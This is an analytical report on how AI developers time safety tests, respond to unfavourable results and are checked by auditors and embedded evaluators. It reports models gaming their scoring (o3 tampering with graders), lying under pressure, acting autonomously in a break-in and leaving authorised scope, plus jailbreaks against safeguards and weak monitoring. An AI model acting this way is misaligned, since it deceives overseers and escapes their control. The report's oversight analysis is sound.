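### Rushed and late tests since 2024

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the final safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before its launch in May. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card that August, 87 days after the release.

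In a submission quoted in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI also stated that outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before deployment. Both accounts could be true, because testers can spend months on early versions while the company leaves only a week to test the nearly finished model. If so, OpenAI had plenty of time to find general weaknesses but little time to find any introduced by late changes.

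In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days later than its policy required. It considered the added risk minimal and said it had used the time to improve the tests. It also lengthened the interval between routine evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but it also made the deadline easier to meet.

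The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers a few days for evaluations that had once taken weeks or months, according to the EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient methods, including automated tests. The EA Crux Project puts the reduction at more than 95%, from over six months for GPT-4 to less than a week for o3. That percentage is too precise, because the six-month figure comes from a company document and the one-week figure from the newspaper's sources, and they may not cover the same work.

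California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Calling a model experimental should therefore be a weaker excuse than it was in 2025, though companies can still argue about what counts as a substantial modification. That question could matter for cases like the Deep Think upgrade, which was released six weeks after the law took effect.

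OpenAI also slowed the release of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests once a Critical rating seemed possible, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It released the model in stages, beginning with a limited set of organisations.

### Time and access for outside testers

OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini describes outside testing in unusual detail. METR worked on the models for 15 days, using earlier checkpoints and a subset of OpenAI's internal results. METR called this a relatively short time and noted that it had used only simple software to let the models act as agents. OpenAI also gave early access to the US and UK government institutes, and two private groups tested the models for deception and hacking skills.

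In those 15 days, METR found that o3 cheated in about 1% of all attempts by exploiting the way a task was scored. In one task, it successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 runs. Behaviour that occurs in only 1% of attempts is easy to miss in a short test. If each attempt is independent, a tester who runs 50 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no cheating. With 500 attempts, that chance is less than 1%.

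METR's testing of o3 had limits that more time would not have fixed. METR looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and saw no sign of it in o3's outputs. But it warned that outputs might not reveal sandbagging, and that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. It added that outsiders can give only limited assurance if they don't test a model until training has finished.

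A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards before release. Its experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

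OpenAI replied that it had fixed the weakness, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public has only OpenAI's word for this, but accepts that the model may be safe. The government institute that had broken an earlier version could not properly repeat its test on the final one. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by delaying the release until the institute had done so.

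Other developers have disclosed less about outside testing. In 2025, Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British or American institute, although the British institute had tested earlier Gemini models. xAI cited third-party tests of Grok 4's hacking ability without naming the tester.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of outside testers. But the seven reviewers gave OpenAI only a C+, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−. These grades reflect expert judgement across several kinds of testing, so they don't measure how much time or access outside testers had.

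### What a late report proves

When a developer publishes its safety report after releasing a model, people start using the model without the test results. If the developer had promised to publish the results by release, it broke that promise, whether or not it had finished testing. Until the report comes out, outside researchers also can't challenge a weak test or warn users about a risk they haven't heard of.

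Whether the tests were late as well is usually a matter of probability. Suppose that one release in ten goes ahead with unfinished tests. A late report follows 80% of those releases, because there is little to publish, and 20% of the others, because writing takes time. Then the chance that the tests were unfinished, given a late report, is:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31

These figures are invented, but they show that late publication can triple the chance that a company hadn't finished its checks before release and still leave it more likely than not that it had. To be more certain, an outsider needs evidence about the tests themselves, such as a result dated after the release, a tester's account of missing access, or an admission by the company. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 is the best-established case of a late test of a leading model, and it is known because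 Anthropic disclosed it.

Publishing a report on time also doesn't prove that testing finished early enough to matter. An AI company can publish on release day after fixing the launch date long before, much as some World Bank appraisals came after managers had chosen the project. If a card listed when each test ended and when the company approved the release, outsiders could check whether the tests finished before the decision.

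## What AI developers do when a check comes back unfavourable

A developer can finish every test on time and still disregard the results. The evidence on whether developers act on results comes from cases where a result, taken at face value, called for a delay or an expensive safeguard.

In the public cases since May 2025, developers responded in one of four ways: they applied the safeguard or held the model back, reinterpreted the rule, exempted the model, or changed the rule. The model seldom clearly failed the check. More often, staff could not show that it was below a threshold, so the response depended largely on whether the company treated that doubt as a reason to act.

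### Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4

Evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build bioweapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the time of the model's release. Anthropic then released the model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which were stronger than those on any of its earlier models.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required them for any model that had reached a threshold and for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be far enough below one. Doubt therefore had the same effect as an unfavourable result, so Anthropic was complying with its policy rather than exceeding it.

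Anthropic's earlier models relied on training to refuse dangerous requests and on defences against opportunistic theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 aims to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. It also adds classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic later reported that it lets some users access models without the blocking classifiers.

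The best evidence that the rule changed Anthropic's behaviour comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and now works on it at the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these topics. Many busy teams had to cooperate to build the classifiers into live products, handle complaints about false alarms and decide who should be exempt. He is unsure whether it was worth it. More than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial.

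It is less clear whether Anthropic met the security half of ASL-3. Karnofsky recalls that some people thought the standard required preventing even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover theft by such insiders, and he believes Anthropic probably met that less demanding standard even without one of the main measures it introduced.

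### Pausing and limiting Astra

OpenAI also acted without being certain when it paused some work on its Astra model in August 2026. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it stopped certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The hold on larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra lasted longer, and OpenAI restarted one of them on 28 August. Four days later, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

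By then OpenAI had stronger evidence of what Astra could do. In tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI delayed Astra and began releasing it on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, but gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. It also accepted safeguards that made the product less convenient. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a task sent through the developer interface would stop.

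OpenAI attributed its slower pace to both the Astra results and the break-in at Hugging Face, so the checklist was not the only cause. The break-in would have put pressure on any company to tighten security. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so other safeguards had to catch those requests.

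In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, so OpenAI's staff had to work out what protection a Critical model needed when they already had one that the company wanted to release.

OpenAI's next decision probably cost it more. It shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September. On 18 November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

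The reported fault was in the model's behaviour, whereas the framework's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do. Under the framework, OpenAI judges whether a model behaves well enough for release. A company that wanted to launch could probably have found a way, so this is the strongest public example of a developer accepting an unfavourable result.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a table

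In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule this out and applied its safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

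The dispute concerns a different safeguard, protection against misaligned behaviour. The *Preparedness Framework* has a table that describes the risks at each level in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For a High cyber rating, the safeguards column requires this protection "for large-scale internal deployment" and adds no other condition. The risk column describes how a model might evade OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

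OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of such models for five months, but not in real time. It acknowledges in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the formal safeguards report the framework calls for. In a note, it adds that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but it lacked a robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

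OpenAI's reading has some basis. A safeguard is normally meant to address the risk it is listed beside, and this risk depends on autonomy. Another part of the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is rated High in any category. That provision would be partly redundant if every model rated High for cyberattacks already needed the safeguards, though it would still add something for biology and AI research.

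Critics rejected the claim that the wording was ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, as saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. It also noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the wording clear.

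Another passage in the framework supports the critics' reading. It lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments that OpenAI can make in a safeguards report, so the company could have relied on the same fact without reinterpreting the rule. OpenAI told Nolan that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. A safeguards report would have required the company to give the evidence for that judgement and the doubts about it.

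OpenAI acted as though the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it proceeded as though the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well. The system card reports that the US government's testing centre observed the model finding new results after tens of hours of work. This makes a lack of autonomy harder to assume, though it does not prove the model could carry out an attack alone.

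Some tests of the misuse safeguards also went badly. Outside testers looked for universal jailbreaks, prompts that would get past OpenAI's monitoring system on all six harmful requests they were given. They submitted 21 attempts in 1,375 hours, and six worked fully and 14 partly. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests.

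OpenAI released the model even though testers had jailbroken it. It described the jailbreaks as "not blocking" and planned to fix them later. It argued that such jailbreaks would be hard to find and that other monitoring could still catch the people who used them. That may be right, since a system with several layers of protection can tolerate a weak one. But outsiders can't tell how bad the result would have had to be to stop the release, because the system card gives no threshold for the number of successful jailbreaks.

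### The same dispute after July

The break-in at Hugging Face, in which models reportedly operated on their own for days, revived the argument about autonomy. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the required safeguards were, now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. Even under OpenAI's February reading of the rule, such a model would need those safeguards for large-scale internal use. OpenAI could still reply that the break-in happened during an evaluation and that the rule mentions only internal deployment.

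By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. The change came nine months after the company admitted that its monitoring was inadequate for a safeguards report.

Critics also asked whether the July models had reached the Critical level. Johnston thought they had, on "a plain reading", but conceded that the wording left room for doubt. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, but the flaws used in July may not have been severe enough. It can also qualify through a new kind of attack on a hardened target. This route has no severity requirement, but somebody has to decide whether the attack was new and the target hardened.

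When Fortune asked whether the models met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer directly and pointed to an ongoing review. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently never gave that rating to the unreleased model involved in July. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it considered the rating and decided against it or chose not to consider it.

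### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025, xAI published a policy with an unusually precise rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. The test separates dishonesty from error by first asking neutral questions to establish what a model treats as true, then asking about the same thing in a situation that gives the model a reason to answer differently. If the second answer contradicts the first, it counts as a lie. A model that is mistaken gives the same wrong answer both times and does not lose marks.

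A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, xAI reasoned that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

This has some merit. MASK tests what a model asserts under pressure, while a programmer mostly wants working code. If nobody asks a model about politics or company scandals, it has fewer occasions to tell the lies that MASK provokes.

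But programmers also rely on a coding model's reports about its own work, such as whether it ran the tests and whether they passed. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. If xAI thought the test unsuitable for coding models, it could have written an exception into the policy. It published the rule only a week before the release, when it must have known a coding model was coming.

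Unlike OpenAI's table, xAI's rule as Gallagher describes it sets a precise threshold, which leaves little room for interpretation. The model was well over that threshold. A precise threshold makes an exemption easy to spot, but a company can still exempt a model if it also decides which models the threshold covers.

Gallagher adds that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". xAI's limit concerns lying, so this is probably the rate of lying, which would mean the model narrowly passed. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would be hard to distinguish from a narrow failure. The rule may have led xAI to make the model more honest, or to train it until it passed this particular test. A different honesty test could help show which happened.

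### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. The old policy linked each capability threshold to required safeguards, and many people understood it to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not put them in place. The new policy sets out what the whole industry should do to keep risks low, but Anthropic no longer commits to pausing on its own until it can meet those recommendations itself. Instead, it publishes risk reports on its models and a roadmap of safety goals it intends to meet.

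GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises two of Anthropic's reasons for revising the policy. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, which could misrepresent the risk.

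Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives the fullest account of that incentive. Under the old policy, reaching the next thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have badly damaged Anthropic and, in his view, brought the public little benefit.

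He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He adds that he doesn't think Anthropic "actually made unreasonable calls". The first statement is stronger evidence than the second, because an employee has little reason to invent pressure that embarrasses his company and some reason to believe that his colleagues withstood it.

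Both statements could also be true of a biased process. Suppose a company faces ten borderline judgements, each of which could reasonably go either way. An unbiased panel would decide all ten in the company's favour about one time in a thousand. If the company decided all ten that way, each judgement would be reasonable on its own, but the pattern would be strong evidence of bias. To test Karnofsky's view, an outsider would need a list of all the borderline judgements.

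When the IDB made its checklist score a condition for approval, scores rose and became less informative. This supports part of Karnofsky's argument, since he feared that much the same would happen to capability judgements. But in 2009, when a low score had no consequence, the checklist hardly ever changed a decision. Anthropic's risk reports may be more candid than the old threshold decisions but also easier to ignore.

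Karnofsky thinks embarrassment will be enough of an incentive. In his experience, the old policy worked mainly because people across the company knew that leaders supported a goal, so anyone who endangered that goal met resistance. He expects realistic goals to motivate staff better than impossible ones, but admits it is an open question whether the roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

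### Was it a promise?

Many objections concerned what Anthropic had led people to believe. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. But he had seen few specific examples of who promised what, and he points out that the policy always allowed revision, including when rivals did not follow similar rules.

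METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop, included an escape clause. A developer could continue if rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy without making such a declaration. Karnofsky replies that it had no grounds for one, because he doesn't think the risk from current systems is high. He expects a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous either, and he thinks a declaration during that period would look like a false alarm.

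Another objection is that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answers that he began pushing for the revision in February 2025 and that it took a year of hard work. This shows that Anthropic's staff could not simply ignore the policy, but not that it constrained Anthropic's leaders once they wanted a different one.

Sceptics had predicted this. Gallagher reports that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, recalling after the change that he had called the policy empty. Opus 4 is evidence against that description, since the same policy had led Anthropic to build safeguards that it would probably not have built otherwise. Hermle and Leicht's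 prediction has held up better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

The timing is less suspicious than when a company raises a limit between a failed test and a release. Anthropic announced the new policy openly, and Karnofsky wanted to act well before a model made a decision urgent, because he thought a last-minute change would send a worse signal to other developers. Even so, Anthropic removed the rule partly because it expected an unfavourable result whose consequences it could not accept.

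OpenAI's framework has a narrower provision for the same problem. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Such conditions can't stop a company from rewriting the whole document, but outsiders can compare them with what the company later does.

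### When the safeguard was ready

The safeguards in these cases differed in how much more work they needed when the unfavourable result arrived.

| Case | Safeguard or standard | Ready at the time? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Classifiers against misuse | Largely | Applied |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards against cyber misuse | Yes, with known weaknesses | Applied |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Misalignment safeguards for internal use | No | Rule reinterpreted |
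| Grok Code Fast 1 | Lying on no more than half of the test | No | Model exempted |
| Anthropic's future models | Security against state-backed attackers | No | Rule changed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Protections for a Critical model | No, but built within weeks | Work paused, release limited |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Staying within authorised scope | No | Release shelved |

Developers followed the rule whenever the safeguard was largely ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on ASL-3 when its newest model did not need it, because it expected a later one might. When Opus 4's results came back uncertain, applying the protections was therefore much easier than delaying the model to build them would have been.

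GPT-5.3-Codex offers the closest comparison because OpenAI decided whether to apply safeguards against misuse and misalignment to the same model at the same time. It had spent months on the misuse safeguards, and it applied them because it could not rule out that they were needed. Its misalignment safeguards were not ready, and it concluded that the rule did not require them. OpenAI may have treated the two differently because the misuse safeguards were easier to apply, or because it saw misuse as the more immediate danger, as it has stated.

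With the two Astra models, OpenAI paused work and gave up a planned release, which doesn't fit a simple account based on cost. Both decisions followed an incident that had attracted worldwide attention, which may have made caution less damaging than another failure. They don't show how OpenAI would respond to a similar result without such attention.

### What reaches the public

Publicly known cases are an unreliable guide to how often developers act on unfavourable results, because a company has good reason to announce that it held back a model for safety but little reason to announce that it waived a rule. Suppose developers receive 20 unfavourable results, act on ten and waive the rule in the other ten cases. If the public learns of nine of the actions and three of the waivers, developers will appear to have acted in 75% of cases (nine of 12) rather than 50%.

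Public reports can also understate how often developers act on an unfavourable check. OpenAI routinely applies its safeguards for High biological capability to new models, and journalists seldom report it. Watchdogs look for violations, and a company may drop a dangerous model before anyone outside knows it exists. If the public hears of only four of the ten actions but eight of the ten waivers, the apparent rate of action falls to 33%.

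The way these cases came to light suggests that the public record might be skewed towards the companies that publish the most detail, because they give critics the most to find. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their own precautions. OpenAI disclosed its reinterpretation in a note deep in a long system card, and the Midas Project drew attention to it. The evidence against xAI is a published limit and a test score. If xAI had withheld the score or written a vaguer limit, there might have been no case to report. A developer with no recorded waivers may therefore have followed its rules, or it may have disclosed too little for anyone to know.

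## Who verifies that AI developers followed their own rules

Most outside checks on AI developers start with published documents, because anyone can read them without a company's permission. Two projects have used such documents to score developers, one on safety practices in general and one on a specific set of promises.

### Scoring companies from public documents

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They drew on company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. Each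 expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

Anthropic scored highest on the index with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index lists OpenAI's grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another. The C is consistent with the index's other grades, since a C+ starts at 2.3 and the index rounds down.

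Some of the index's indicators have little to do with whether a company follows its own rules. Companies get credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The index uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks, so those grades don't independently confirm SaferAI's own low scores.

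In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments that companies made from 2023 onwards into 30 yes/no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of 16 companies, they looked for evidence in documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

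Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 75.6%. If both had said yes at random 53% of the time, they would still have agreed on about half the answers, so they achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments, which used undefined phrases such as "advance privacy".

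The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its descriptions of individual companies support the lower figure. Three companies met two of the three indicators and two others must have met one each, which makes eight out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking and related measures, which raised the average score to 92%. The average among companies that did make such models was 84%.

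Both projects therefore mostly measure disclosure. A company loses points if it protects its weights well but doesn't say so, and gains points if it falsely claims to protect them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

Companies sometimes disclose more when asked directly than they have published. In its reply to the institute's questionnaire, OpenAI indicated that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so some of the outside checks came too late for internal deployment.

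### Compliance reviews

Someone with access to a company's files could judge much better whether it followed its own rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to check whether they are following their own frameworks. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework would keep risk low enough if followed, so a company could pass a compliance review even if its framework is inadequate.

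The reviewer first has to make the framework testable. If a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after release, for example, Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking that promise into specific controls, such as naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of these controls and records any departures. This takes more work than marking the original promise "compliant", but two reviewers are more likely to agree.

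No existing type of firm is ideal for checking whether AI developers followed their own rules. The large accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and handle confidential files, but they have little expertise in frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR have that expertise but, according to Homewood and colleagues, no experience of compliance reviews. The researchers suggest combining the two.

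The company would pay the reviewer, who would then have a reason to keep it happy. Reviewers can also misuse what they learn. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a security flaw during a compliance review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce this danger by recording which files a reviewer opens and by showing the most sensitive documents only on their own premises.

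Staff may not speak freely to outside evaluators. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, which would make interview-based reviews less reliable.

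Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. A year later, one of the Future of Life Institute's experts still noted that Anthropic had "no independent audit". METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, but these reviews assess the company's argument about risk, which is closer to an adequacy review than to a check on whether staff followed each step of the policy.

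### Audits and the auditing institute AVERI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader inspections. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with outside standards, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and how its leaders make safety decisions, because a model can do harm without being released to the public.

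The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, which the paper regards as the peak of current practice. The second requires more internal access and less trust in the company's statements, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

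Audit conclusions would also lapse if the company later changed the model, much as a test of an early checkpoint may not apply to the released version. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would see the full report.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent safety audits. It does not plan to become a regular auditor. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that by January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. Its backers include charities, an AI insurer and some current and former employees of AI companies.

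In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that no single donor provides most of AVERI's funding, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others have offered free use of their models. AVERI plans some pilot audits. It also helped write a first standard for evaluators, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard", so the detailed rules an auditor would need are still mostly unwritten.

### Evaluators inside the companies

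In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like that of its employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release is too late to catch incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face and would miss weaknesses outside the model, such as gaps in a company's monitoring. Apollo evaluates AI models and has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from the idea, but the events of July support its point about timing.

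Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangements as fulfilling a weaker commitment, the White House accord.

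The table compares these arrangements with the two proposals.

| | Who pays | What outsiders may see | What they may publish | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | The company | Anything from organisation charts to system logs, by agreement | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | Promised by Anthropic and G42 by May 2025 |
| Audit as Brundage and colleagues propose it | Usually the company, though they want alternatives | Models, training, governance records and staff, depending on the level | A summary or redacted report | First level in use, pilots planned |
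| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic for Accenture, while some non-profits may use their own money | Roughly what an employee sees | Their own findings, but new firms need Anthropic's approval | METR's access began in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Not settled when OpenAI made its pledge | Less than an employee, according to Mowshowitz | Their own findings, with confidential details redacted | Four agreements signed in November 2026 |

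The entries on publication do not mention a dispute over editorial control. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks.

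Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

AI companies have a legitimate reason to keep the details of how they train models secret, since competitors could benefit from them. But an evaluator may need those details to explain why a model is dangerous. Disclosing a major redaction helps readers see that the report leaves out something important, but they still can't tell whether the missing passage would have changed the conclusion.

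Evaluators' financial ties to developers also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own criteria for independence bar evaluators from holding equity in the company. A non-profit that uses its own money avoids the conflict but needs donors. CNBC quotes computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as doubting that the field has a workable business model.

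The number of evaluators may limit what they find. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A small team has to choose what to examine. Suppose a company has neglected four of its 40 controls. A team that tests ten at random has a 30% chance of missing all four, compared with 5% for a team that tests 20. Testing 20 would cost about twice as much, which is little for a company of Anthropic's size but a lot for a non-profit funding its own work.

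METR now works with both companies. Reuters reports that the negotiators had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that rule covered whole organisations instead of individuals, one of the two developers would lose METR, and few other groups could replace it.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

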